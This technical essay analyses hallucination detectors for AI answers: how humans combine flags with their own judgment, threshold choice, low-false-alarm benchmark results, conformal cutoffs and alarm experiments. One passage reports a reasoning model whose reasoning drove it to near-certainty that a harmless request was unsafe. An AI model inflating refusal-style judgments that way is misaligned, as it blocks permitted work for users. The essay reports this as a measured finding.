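If two detectors have independent evidence and the final judge sees both sets in full, their combined sensitivity is √(d′<sub>H</sub>² + d′<sub>A</sub>²), where H stands for the human and A for the aid. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 would reach 1.41. A flag conveys only which side of the threshold the score fell on, so the human can't tell a borderline case from a near-certain one. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best possible result with a yes-or-no alert by trying many alert thresholds and giving the human the optimal cutoffs for each. They found that a simple formula fits these results well:

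$$d' = \sqrt{d'^2_H + d'^2_A - 0.3\,d'_H\,d'_A}$$

The table compares their computed values for a human with a d′ of 1 with the formula and with the limit for continuous evidence.

| Aid's d′ | Best pair with a yes-or-no alert | Formula | Best pair with continuous evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | about 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 2 | about 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

A human and an aid gain most from working together when they are about equally good. If one is much weaker, it adds almost nothing to the other's performance. The formula explains 99.7% of the variation in the computed values, but it is inaccurate for very unequal pairs. If one d′ is less than 0.3 times the other, the formula predicts that the pair will do worse than its better member, which can't happen when the human weighs the evidence optimally.

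The detector in the running example has a d′ of about 2.1. Adding a reader with a d′ of 1 raises this to 2.2 at most, but it still changes which threshold is best. If glancing at a claim adds no cost and the reader uses the optimal cutoffs, the low threshold has the lower expected cost once a miss is about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 4.3 times for a reader who checks every flag. The ratio is lower because the reader can dismiss some of the low threshold's extra false alarms without looking anything up.

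Sensitivity also doesn't measure how much effort an aid saves. Meyer and Kuchar accept that an aid with low sensitivity may be worthwhile if it saves work. Saving work is probably the main benefit for most readers of AI answers.

### When trust doesn't match the detector

The figures above are upper limits, because they assume that the human gives the alert exactly the weight it deserves. To model misplaced trust, Meyer and Kuchar set the gap between the two cutoffs to different multiples of the optimal gap. The pair performs more like the human alone as the gap shrinks, and more like the aid alone as it grows. Too much trust in an aid half as sensitive as the human can therefore leave the pair worse than the human alone, while too little trust in an aid three times as sensitive as the human leaves the pair worse than the aid alone.

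The same thing can happen in the running example. The table is for a reader with a d′ of 1 who sees flags at the low threshold. Its error totals are per 1,000 statements, with each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 20.

| How the reader uses the flags | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct statements checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 35 | 310 | about 600 |
| Gives them half the weight they deserve | 42 | 167 | about 330 |
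| Gives them the right weight | 42 | 112 | about 280 |
| Follows them exactly | 40 | 95 | 295 |

A reader who half trusts the flags does worse than one who always follows them. Even a reader who weighs the flags perfectly against their own judgment reduces the loss from errors by only about 5% compared with always following them. If a product's readers know little about its subject, encouraging them to second-guess a detector this good is likely to do harm.

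*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates two ways in which people can fail to benefit from AI advice. They may take too little of it, or they may be unable to tell good advice from bad. In its model, the AI's advice can rescue a person who would have been wrong or mislead one who would have been right. Rearranging its formula shows that advice improves accuracy when

$$(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\times HR > p_H\,(1-p_{AI})\times FAR$$

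Here p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>AI</sub> are the accuracies of the person and the AI. HR is the share of good advice that the person accepts when their own judgment is wrong, and FAR is the share of bad advice that they accept when their own judgment is right. A person who is right 90% of the time, advised by an AI that is right 70% of the time, has to accept good advice at nearly four times the rate of bad advice to break even. If the accuracies are reversed, accepting all advice raises the person's accuracy from 70% to 90%. Making a flag more prominent would probably increase acceptance of both good and bad advice. Showing a source beside the flag is more likely to help readers tell good advice from bad.

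Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone in only about 30% of cases.

### Does a lay reader have independent evidence?

Meyer and Kuchar's most important assumption is that the human's evidence and the aid's are uncorrelated given the true state. They note that correlation is common in practice and reduces the benefit. For two equally good detectors with a d′ of 1 and continuous evidence, a correlation of r between their errors lowers the limit on their combined d′ from 1.41 to √(2/(1 + r)), which is 1.15 when r is 0.5. Hallucinations are likely to produce such a correlation, because a reader who judges by fluency and a detector based on token probabilities can both miss a wrong date that the model has firmly learned. A detector's errors should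 be less correlated with the reader's if it compares the answer with a source document the reader hasn't seen.

Guo and colleagues argue that when the correlation between a human's errors and an AI's exceeds a critical value, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. It is plausible that combining helps less as the correlation rises, but the critical value is doubtful. Their formula for it is an approximation for judges who are close to guessing. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives 3.2, while their text gives 0.8, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

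A lay reader may also have no evidence at all, like some users described by Douer and Meyer (2019) in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, who have to act on a system's recommendation without any way to evaluate it. Douer and Meyer measure a person's responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the system's output is known, which is zero for someone who always follows the flag. In their experiments, participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was better at it than they were.

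In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) model a person who uses the AI's stated confidence to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Someone whose own answers are no better than chance should always accept the AI's answer, so it makes no difference how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That would make flags useless to the readers who know least. But the model doesn't let the person look anything up. A reader who can look things up benefits from knowing what to check, even without any opinion on the claim.

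Most readers can probably tell genuine answers from hallucinated ones better than chance, and evidence seems to increase this sensitivity. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 US adults to rate the accuracy of answers to general questions. Participants rated genuine answers highest, answers with minor hallucinations lower, and answers with major hallucinations lowest. Ratings of hallucinated answers fell both when participants were given web search results and when they ran the searches themselves. Running their own searches also raised their ratings of genuine answers. The researchers had instructed language models to write the false answers, so these may have been easier or harder to spot than natural errors.

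A reader's sensitivity can be high when the evidence is at hand. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 participants an image for six seconds and then an AI-written sentence about it, which was false half the time. Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly, equivalent to a d′ of about 2. That is nearly as good as the detector in the running example, and two such detectors could reach about 2.7 together if they were independent. Checking a legal citation is harder than remembering what was in a picture, but the result is a good reason to put the relevant source passage next to a flag.

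Meyer and Kuchar's model also assumes that an alert doesn't change the quality of the human's evidence. But they mention an earlier experiment in which people seemed to discriminate differently when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Hallucination flags are meant to improve the reader's evidence. A lay reader may have a d′ near zero at first glance and 2 or more after looking the claim up, so the flag's main purpose is to prompt the lookup.

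Lookups can also fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence that did reveal it. Imperfect checks favour a higher threshold. If two-minute checks find only 70% of errors, an undetected error has to waste about 15 minutes before the low threshold is better, compared with 10.5 minutes if checks always succeed.

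Three of the model's simpler assumptions are also doubtful for AI answers. The first is that whoever judges a statement bears the consequences of being wrong, but a consultant's client may be harmed by an error that the consultant didn't check. The second is that a miss has the same consequences with or without a warning, but a lawyer who ignores a flag on an invented case may face more blame than one who never saw a flag. The third is that events are independent, but one wrong date can make the next three sentences wrong.

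### Compliance and reliance

Compliance, the reader's response to a flag, should depend only on the detector's precision, which is the probability that a flagged statement is false. Reliance, the response to the absence of a flag, should depend only on how often unflagged statements are false. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler make this argument in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* and measure both responses by the reader's cutoff. Compliance is how far the cutoff falls when an alert appears, and reliance is how far it rises when none does. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the cutoff should fall by 0.63 with an alert and rise by 1.01 without one. The rise is larger because the alert goes off so readily that its absence is stronger evidence than its presence.

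Lowering the threshold should therefore reduce compliance and increase reliance. In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 40 at the high threshold and by 8 at the low one. The absence of a flag divides them by about 1.7 at the high threshold and by 4.5 at the low one. (Wiczorek and colleagues found that real reliance also depended on precision, contrary to this theory.)

A reader with no knowledge of the subject should check flagged statements if the flags' precision is above the break-even probability from the expected-cost rule, and accept unflagged statements if their error rate is below it. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 4.8%, and both conditions hold at both thresholds. When a miss is 50 times as bad, the break-even probability is about 2%. Unflagged statements at the high threshold are wrong 3.1% of the time, so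 a careful reader would have to check those too, and the flags would not affect what the reader checks. At the low threshold, the error rate is 1.2%, so the reader can safely skip unflagged statements, which is much of a low threshold's value when stakes are high.

### How much compliance a low threshold can lose

Suppose readers have no evidence of their own and check 90% of flags at the high threshold. They catch 18 of the 20 flagged errors. The low threshold flags 40 errors, so readers catch more than 18 only if they check more than 45% of its flags. In general, readers catch more errors at the low threshold if its hit rate multiplied by its compliance rate (the share of flags they check) is greater than the same product at the high threshold. Here the low threshold's hit rate is twice as high, so readers catch more errors with it unless compliance falls by half or more.

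The low threshold needs somewhat higher compliance to justify its cost, because readers also check more correct statements. At 45% compliance they would make about 61 checks to find 18 errors, compared with 27 checks at the high threshold. The compliance at which total costs are equal depends on how bad a miss is:

| Net cost of a miss, in false alarms | Compliance needed at the low threshold |
|---|---|
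| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 46% |

Precision is 30% at the low threshold and 68% at the high one. If readers checked flags in proportion to precision, they would catch about 12 errors at the low threshold and 14 at the high one. Under the expected-cost rule, they would check all the flags or none, but readers may not follow that rule. A team choosing between thresholds therefore needs to know how the share of flags readers check changes with the threshold.

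The 45% figure also depends on readers skipping flags at random. A reader with a d′ of 1 who checked the 45% of flags they found most doubtful at the low threshold would catch about 29 errors, compared with about 19 if they checked 90% of flags at the high threshold. For this reader, the break-even compliance is about 25%. Falling compliance is therefore less worrying if readers mostly skip flags on claims they know to be true.

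### One threshold or two

Of the 135 statements flagged at the low threshold, about 30 also score above the high threshold. 68% of those are false, compared with 19% of the other 105. Readers who see identical flags can't tell these groups apart. A likelihood alarm would show a weak warning for scores between the two thresholds and a strong warning for scores above the higher one. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk explain in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that this extra information can help operators decide when to respond.

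In theory, two warning levels are never worse than one, because a reader can get the same result as the high threshold alone by ignoring weak warnings, or the same result as the low threshold alone by treating both levels alike. The benefit is greatest when readers have different stakes. The table gives the total loss per 1,000 statements for readers who know nothing about the subject and respond optimally to warnings.

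| Warnings shown | A miss is 3 times as bad as a false alarm | A miss is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold only | 125 | 295 |
| High threshold only | about 100 | about 610 |
| Both levels | about 100 | 295 |

If every reader has a cost ratio of 20, the second warning level is nearly useless because readers should check both kinds of warning anyway. It reduces the total cost by only about 1% for a reader with a d′ of 1.

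The argument for a single threshold is that readers may not use two levels as the theory requires. They have to learn what each level means, and weak warnings may make them take strong ones less seriously. If compliance with strong warnings fell from 90% to 60%, readers would catch 12 of those errors instead of 18, and they would have to check 30% of the weak warnings to make up the difference. Readers might also treat both levels the same, in which case the second would only add clutter. Experiments have given mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a third alert state, and *Do we really need more stages?* found the fewest misses with a single strict threshold.

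A threshold that readers can adjust, as in Villavicencio and colleagues' interface, avoids some of these problems. Each reader sees only one kind of flag, and readers with different stakes can still set different thresholds. But readers then have to judge for themselves how bad a miss would be, and someone who asks for fewer flags to reduce clutter may not realise how many errors now go unflagged.

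## Benchmark tests: what detectors catch at low false alarm rates

The detector in the running example catches 40% of hallucinations at a 1% false alarm rate and 80% at a 10% rate. Most papers make it hard to tell whether real detectors do as well, because they report accuracy or AUROC, and neither measures how many hallucinations a detector catches when false alarms have to be rare.

### Why AUROC and accuracy mislead

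AUROC averages the hit rate over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Few products could tolerate false alarm rates above 10% or so, and rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) tested a score based on how much wording a model's repeated answers share. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.856 but caught no hallucinations at a 10% false alarm rate. About a tenth of the correct answers must therefore have scored at least as high as every hallucination. A score with this fault can still have an AUROC of about 0.9 if it ranks the other correct answers below every hallucination.

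Accuracy has a different problem. It depends on the benchmark's mix of true and false items and on a default cutoff not chosen for the product. Lynx-8B, an open-weight model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, has an accuracy of 83% and a false alarm rate of 17.3% on a standard benchmark. If 50 of 1,000 statements were false, at the same rates it would catch about 41 of them and wrongly flag about 164 true ones, so four in five flags would be wrong.

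### Hit rates at a 1% false alarm rate

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning’s Razor*, measured what happens to the hit rate when the cutoff is strict enough to keep false alarms at 1%. They used HaluBench, which combines six datasets. Each item has a question, a source text and an answer, and the detector has to judge whether the source supports the answer. They tested ten detectors:

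- five general-purpose Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters
- three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1)
- two models fine-tuned for the task, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

Each detector ends its output with PASS or FAIL. The score is the probability the model assigns to FAIL at that point, divided by the combined probability of both words. The default cutoff is 0.5. The table shows the results for Lynx-8B when it reasons before the verdict.

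| Dataset | False alarm rate, default cutoff | Hit rate, default cutoff | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 4.2% | 95.6% | 57.4% | 96.0% |
| HaluEval | 15.0% | 83.4% | 43.5% | 68.3% |
| PubMedQA | 11.6% | 85.0% | 20.6% | 59.6% |
| RAGTruth | 12.2% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 32.5% |
| FinanceBench | 36.2% | 76.0% | 5.0% | 17.2% |
| DROP | 45.0% | 76.4% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
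| Average, weighted by size | 17.3% | 82.9% | 35.4% | 60.5% |

The weighted average falls from 82.9% to 35.4%, which is close to the 40% in the running example. The unweighted average across the six datasets is 22.7%, but the variation between datasets matters more than either average. At a 1% false alarm rate, Lynx-8B misses at least 95% of hallucinations on both DROP, which tests reasoning over the details of a paragraph, and FinanceBench, which asks about financial documents.

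A 1% limit on false alarms therefore doesn't ensure that flags are useful. If 50 of 1,000 statements are false, a detector with the DROP hit rate would catch one or two of them and raise about ten false alarms. With the CovidQA hit rate, it would catch about 29 and raise the same number of false alarms. A team that chooses a limit before measuring the hit rate on its own kind of text could get either result.

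### How reasoning changes the scores

When Lynx-8B classifies text without reasoning first, its accuracy falls from 83.0% to 71.9% and its AUROC from 0.876 to 0.843, but its hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate rises from 35.4% to 46.5%. The two modes are almost equal at a 5% false alarm rate, and reasoning gives the higher hit rate at 15%. A team that compared the modes by accuracy or AUROC would therefore pick the worse one for a strict threshold. All ten detectors had a higher average hit rate without reasoning at a 1% false alarm rate, but the gain ranged from about one percentage point for the smallest Llama model to 18 for the largest Qwen model.

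Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the models after each word of reasoning and asked for a verdict. In one example, from a parallel test on detecting unsafe requests, a user asked for a script for a video about making money with AI tools. The model initially put the probability that this harmless request was unsafe at 9%, but raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Averaged over many false alarms, the score rose steadily towards certainty in both the safety and the hallucination tests.

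A likely explanation is that the model makes its verdict match the reasoning it has already written. After several sentences arguing that an answer is unsupported, it is nearly certain to write FAIL, whether or not the argument is sound. The final probability therefore no longer reflects the model's uncertainty about which argument to write. Most scores end up below 0.1 or above 0.9, with false alarms among the highest, so raising the cutoff removes hits and false alarms together.

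Reasoning sometimes helps at strict thresholds. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at 1% false alarms with reasoning and 26.6% without, because its reasoning led to very few false alarms on that dataset. Averaging the scores from the two modes requires running the detector twice, but it raised QwQ-32B's hit rate across the six datasets to 58.0%, compared with 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without. Accuracy was also slightly higher.

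A detector can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which helps when a team can't read token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score for QwQ-32B, but only on the safety datasets. Without reasoning, at a 1% false alarm rate, the average hit rate was 30.6% for token probabilities and 10.0% for stated confidence, which caught nothing on five of the nine datasets. With reasoning, the hit rate for token probabilities fell to 16.8% and the rate for stated confidence rose to 15.5%.

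The two scores ranked the items similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. Stated confidence seems to fall short because models use only a few round numbers. If a detector gives 3% of the correct answers a 100% chance of being wrong, any cutoff that flags anything has a false alarm rate of at least 3%. The same problem would probably occur with hallucinations, but the gap may not be as large.

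### Results from newer detectors

A stronger general-purpose model can do much better than Lynx-8B. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which human annotators had found 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, or about three reviews. Qwen3-32B, after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data, caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, for a false alarm rate of 22.1%. About 85% of Claude's flags were right, compared with 7% of Qwen's.

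These figures are especially useful because hallucinations were rare, as they are in most products. Switching from Claude to Qwen would catch three more hallucinations but add about 250 false alarms, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. But with only 20 hallucinations in the test, a detector that caught 17 could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from 62% to 97%.

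General-purpose models also did better than dedicated detectors on video. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* gave detectors a true statement about each clip and an altered one. Gemini-3-Flash judged both correctly for 83.6% of clips, and the best of four dedicated detectors did so for 34.6%. Random guessing would get 25%. The test didn't hold the false alarm rate fixed, so it doesn't show which detector would be best at a strict threshold.

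A detector's overall hit rate can hide kinds of error that it often misses. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) checked an automatic detector against human labels on 50 samples of financial text. The detector caught 98.9% of overt hallucinations but missed 46.6% of errors about the size of a figure and 45.7% of unsupported implicit claims. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a similar split for a detector allowed to flag up to 30% of correct answers. It caught 66% of all hallucinations on TriviaQA, but 92% of those the paper calls "flickering" and only 58% of those it calls "ghost".

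### Hallucinations that the model is sure of

Scores based on a model's uncertainty work poorly on errors the model is sure of. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are among wrong answers to questions the model can answer. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. They then asked these questions again with differently worded instructions. With realistic wording, the models got between 4% and 11% of them wrong. In one case, an instruction to be truthful and accurate changed Llama's answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

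Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they set the threshold between certain and uncertain where it best separated wrong answers from correct ones. A detector using that threshold would miss all the high-certainty errors. At a 1% false alarm rate it would probably miss more, since it would flag only the least certain answers.

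The range of 9% to 43% covers only hallucinations on questions whose answers the model knew. On other questions, it might be more hesitant or might have learned a wrong answer thoroughly. The models are also small and date from 2024. However, the larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, and instruction tuning made Mistral more certain of its errors. About 20% of the original Mistral model's hallucinations had a certainty of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a certainty of 0.9 or higher.

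These confident errors also tended to recur when the wording changed, so asking again is a poor check. Probes detected them better than methods based on certainty did. The researchers improved their probe further by adding more confident errors to its training data, but it still missed many.

### Setting a cutoff with a guarantee

A team can set a cutoff from labelled examples without assuming that the scores are calibrated or follow bell curves. The method, conformal prediction, compares each new score with the scores of statements known to be correct. It is a practical way to apply the Neyman–Pearson approach of limiting false alarms. For a new statement, the conformal p-value is

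$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of known correct statements scoring at least as high}}{1+n}$$

where n is the number of known correct statements. The product flags the new statement if p is no higher than the permitted false alarm rate.

Suppose a team has 999 correct statements and permits a 1% false alarm rate. Then p is at most 1% only if nine or fewer of the 999 score at least as high as the new statement, so the team flags any statement that scores above the 990th lowest score. A new correct statement is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top ten and being flagged. Ties can only lower that chance. A team needs at least 99 correct statements to use a 1% limit. With 98, even a score above all of them would give a p-value of 1/99, just over the limit.

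The argument requires exchangeability, the assumption that the new correct statement and the 999 old ones were equally likely to come in any order. Random draws from the same pool meet this assumption. The assumption fails if the 999 come from encyclopedia questions and users ask about tax law, or if the company has since changed the underlying model. The method also doesn't guarantee a high hit rate, since a detector that scored statements at random would meet the same false alarm limit and catch 1% of hallucinations.

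Even with exchangeability, the 1% is an average over the sets of 999 statements that the team might have drawn. For any one set, the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A team that wants 95% confidence of staying within 1% should use the 995th lowest score instead. In the running example, this would reduce the hit rate from about 40% to about 32%.

Li and colleagues extend the method to several scores at once, with a guarantee of this stricter kind. They calculate a p-value for each score and sort them from lowest to highest. With K scores and a permitted false alarm rate of α, the method flags an item if, for some j, the j-th lowest p-value is at most

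$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}\times\frac{j}{K}$$

Here ε is a safety margin that shrinks as the set of correct examples grows. The sum in the denominator allows for correlation between scores. With seven scores, a 10% limit and no margin, a flag can come from one very unusual score (a p-value below about 0.6%) or from several moderately unusual ones (for example, two below 1.1% or all seven below 3.9%).

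Tests of the combination of scores used four open-weight models, with 1,000 correct examples for calibration. At 10% false alarms, the combination caught 72% to 90% of hallucinations on three question-answering datasets, in line with the 80% in the running example. It beat the best single score in every case, by up to about six percentage points. On mathematics problems, with two other models, it caught only 18% and 44%, while the score based on shared wording caught 33% and 64% on its own. Each score added to the combination makes the test for every score stricter, so adding a useless one can reduce the share of hallucinations caught.

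These tests label whole questions rather than individual statements. On most datasets, a question counted as correct only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference. The detector therefore predicts whether a question tends to produce wrong answers, but a product that shows one answer needs a prediction about that answer.

Guarantees are less useful when a detector gives many statements the same score. Sarmah and colleagues used conformal prediction to set cutoffs for three software libraries that score how faithful an answer is to its source, all using GPT-4o-mini on the same HaluBench items. With the most flexible calibration model they tried, a nominal confidence level of 90% gave faithfulness cutoffs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.08. For two of the libraries, the cutoff was the same at 90%, 95% and 97.5% because the scores clustered at a few values. This version of the method can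 also leave an answer undecided, and at the 90% level it did so for about 60% of the answers in each library. About a fifth of the items long enough to score had already dropped out because a library returned no number for them. A product would need a rule for such cases, since readers may take the absence of a flag to mean that the detector found nothing wrong.

### How many labelled statements a test needs

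Measuring a low false alarm rate takes more labelled data than many teams might expect. If the true rate is r, the number of correct statements needed to estimate it within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 correct statements. A smaller test can make a detector look better than it is. For example, a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 correct statements could still have a false alarm rate of 1%.

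The hit rate is harder to measure because hallucinations are rare. At a 5% base rate, a random sample with 1,500 correct statements would contain only about 80 hallucinations, enough to estimate a hit rate of 40% within about 11 points. Getting within five points takes about 370 hallucinations, or 7,400 randomly chosen statements. A team can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring statements and adjusting for this when calculating the hit rate. The team also can't use the same statements to set the cutoff and to test it. When Li and colleagues set aside 2,000 correct examples for calibration instead of 1,000, between 188 and 1,068 remained for checking false alarms, and their results varied more between runs.

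Mistakes in the labels matter most at low false alarm rates. If 1% of the statements labelled correct are really hallucinations, and the detector catches half of them, the measured false alarm rate rises by half a point, which is a small error at a 17% rate but a large one at 1%. Li and colleagues also show that results can depend heavily on the labelling method. On one model's answers to the HaluEval questions, the score based on shared wording caught 41% of hallucinations at a 10% false alarm rate when the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, but none when a language model supplied the labels.

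### Whether cutoffs transfer

The default cutoff of 0.5 gives Lynx-8B a false alarm rate of 4% on CovidQA and 45% on DROP. A team that tested the detector only on Covid questions would greatly underestimate its false alarm rate on passages like those in DROP. Calibration on one dataset doesn't solve this, and Goswami and Kurra needed a different cutoff for each task even after calibrating the scores.

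Setting the cutoff on a mixture of datasets may be safer. When Li and colleagues drew 3,000 correct examples from two question-answering datasets combined, hit rates at a 10% false alarm rate changed by less than two percentage points. But both datasets were also in the test, so the result doesn't show that a cutoff would hold on a third. A cutoff set on a mixture also controls only the average false alarm rate. If half the traffic is trivia and half is medical, a 1% overall rate could mean 0.2% on trivia and 1.8% on medicine.

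Transfer between models can fail more severely, because changing the model can reverse what a score means. Li and colleagues tested one score that groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. On a dataset of conversational questions, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.86 for four older models but 0.34 for Qwen3-4B, a newer reasoning model. That is worse than guessing, so flags based on the score would be more common on correct items than on hallucinations, and adjusting the cutoff would not fix this. The researchers attribute the low AUROC to longer answers, which differ slightly in meaning each time even when they are right.

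How well a probe works also seems to depend on whether it was trained on the model it is checking. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe trained on errors from one style of prompt worked almost as well on other styles, as long as the model was the same. Different models made largely different errors on questions that both could answer, and a probe was less effective when trained on another model's data. Even within one model, a direction that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on science questions helped to identify right answers in school and university subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

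All of these tests used English text. A cutoff set on English may not work in other languages, because models may be less accurate in them and may split their words into more tokens, which changes token probabilities. Until someone tests this, a product offered in several languages needs labelled data in each.

### Many claims in one answer

If an answer has 30 correct claims, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

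$$1-0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

With a false alarm rate of 1% per claim, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer is still 26%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a rate of about 0.17% per claim. At that rate, the detector in the running example would catch only about 20% of hallucinations, and the conformal method would need at least 585 correct claims to set a cutoff.

False alarms within an answer are probably not independent, because its claims often share a topic and a source. If false alarms cluster, fewer answers contain any, and those that do contain more on average, but the expected number is still 1.5 per answer.

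Whether a team should correct for the number of claims depends on the harm a false flag does. If each false flag only takes the reader two minutes to check, the expected-cost rule applies to each claim separately, however long the answer is. A correction makes sense if a single false flag leads readers to distrust the whole answer, or if a product flags whole answers. When a product flags whole answers, precision may not be the main problem. If 5% of claims are false, independently of each other, 79% of answers with 30 claims contain at least one error, so even a perfect detector would flag most of them, and readers would have little idea where to look.

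The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. *GridAnchor* (2026) applies it to conformal p-values to check messages between AI agents that manage energy supplies. Suppose an answer has 30 claims and a team would accept a third of its flags being wrong. The procedure flags the claim with the lowest p-value if that value is at most 1.1%, the two lowest if both are at most 2.2%, the three lowest if all are at most 3.3%, and so on. A claim is therefore more likely to be flagged if other claims in the answer also look doubtful.

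This limit is weaker than a guarantee of precision, because it averages over answers and counts an answer with no flags as having no wrong ones. If every claim in an answer is correct, any flag on it is wrong, so the procedure may put false flags on up to a third of such answers. If most answers are entirely correct, well over a third of all flags could be wrong.

A team that mainly wants to avoid false flags on correct answers can calibrate on whole answers instead. *GridAnchor* gives most messages the score of their highest-scoring claim. If the team scores 999 entirely correct answers this way and sets the cutoff at the 990th lowest score, it would falsely flag at most 1% of new correct answers on average. This limit holds if the answers are exchangeable, even if the claims within them are not independent. Long answers would still get more false flags than short ones unless the team sets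 a separate cutoff for each range of lengths.

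## Laboratory experiments on alarms: false alarms compared with misses

A low threshold catches more hallucinations than a high one only if readers keep checking flags that are often wrong. Psychologists have studied the same problem for decades with alarms in simulated cockpits, control rooms and factories. People who have had many false alarms often respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, a pattern called the cry-wolf effect. In a laboratory, researchers can change how often an alarm gives false alarms or misses while keeping the task the same.

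### Equal numbers of false alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, directly compared false alarms with misses. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while also pressing a key whenever a gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it left its range in half of each student's 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, another had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that were right on 48 of the 80 trials. One of these imperfect aids caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

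| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with 32 false alarms | Aid with 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' d′ in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | no alarms | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms lowered compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students whose aid missed failures. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before they answered, but they also wrongly agreed with 35% of false alarms. Misses did not lower compliance, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as quickly as if it were perfect.

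False alarms also seemed to lower reliance, which Dixon and colleagues measured through the joystick task. An aid that never misses a failure gives people no reason to watch the gauge while it is silent, so they should track the target well until an alarm sounds. But average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243 with the aid that raised false alarms, compared with 182 with the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 in the other two groups. (The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant.)

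The researchers offer three possible explanations. Frequent alarms may disrupt the other task, false alarms may reduce trust in the whole aid because they are more noticeable than misses, or students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. The researchers doubt the last explanation because the students then took longer to decide, but it is plausible because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect an alarm nearly every time. A hallucination detector that flags 135 of 1,000 statements gives readers much less reason to prepare for the next flag.

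The high failure rate limits what the experiment can show about rarer errors. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 80% of the normal trials, yet its alarms were right 56% of the time because half the trials contained a failure. At a base rate of 5%, the same rates would give a precision of about 6%. The students were also much better at the task than the aids, whose d′ was about 1.4. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, such an aid could raise a person with a d′ of 3.03 to about 3.1 at best. A reader who knows nothing about a subject could gain more from a detector. Each group had only seven or eight people after one exclusion, so the lack of a significant difference between the miss-prone aid and no aid is weak evidence that misses are harmless.

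### The cry-wolf effect at different levels of precision

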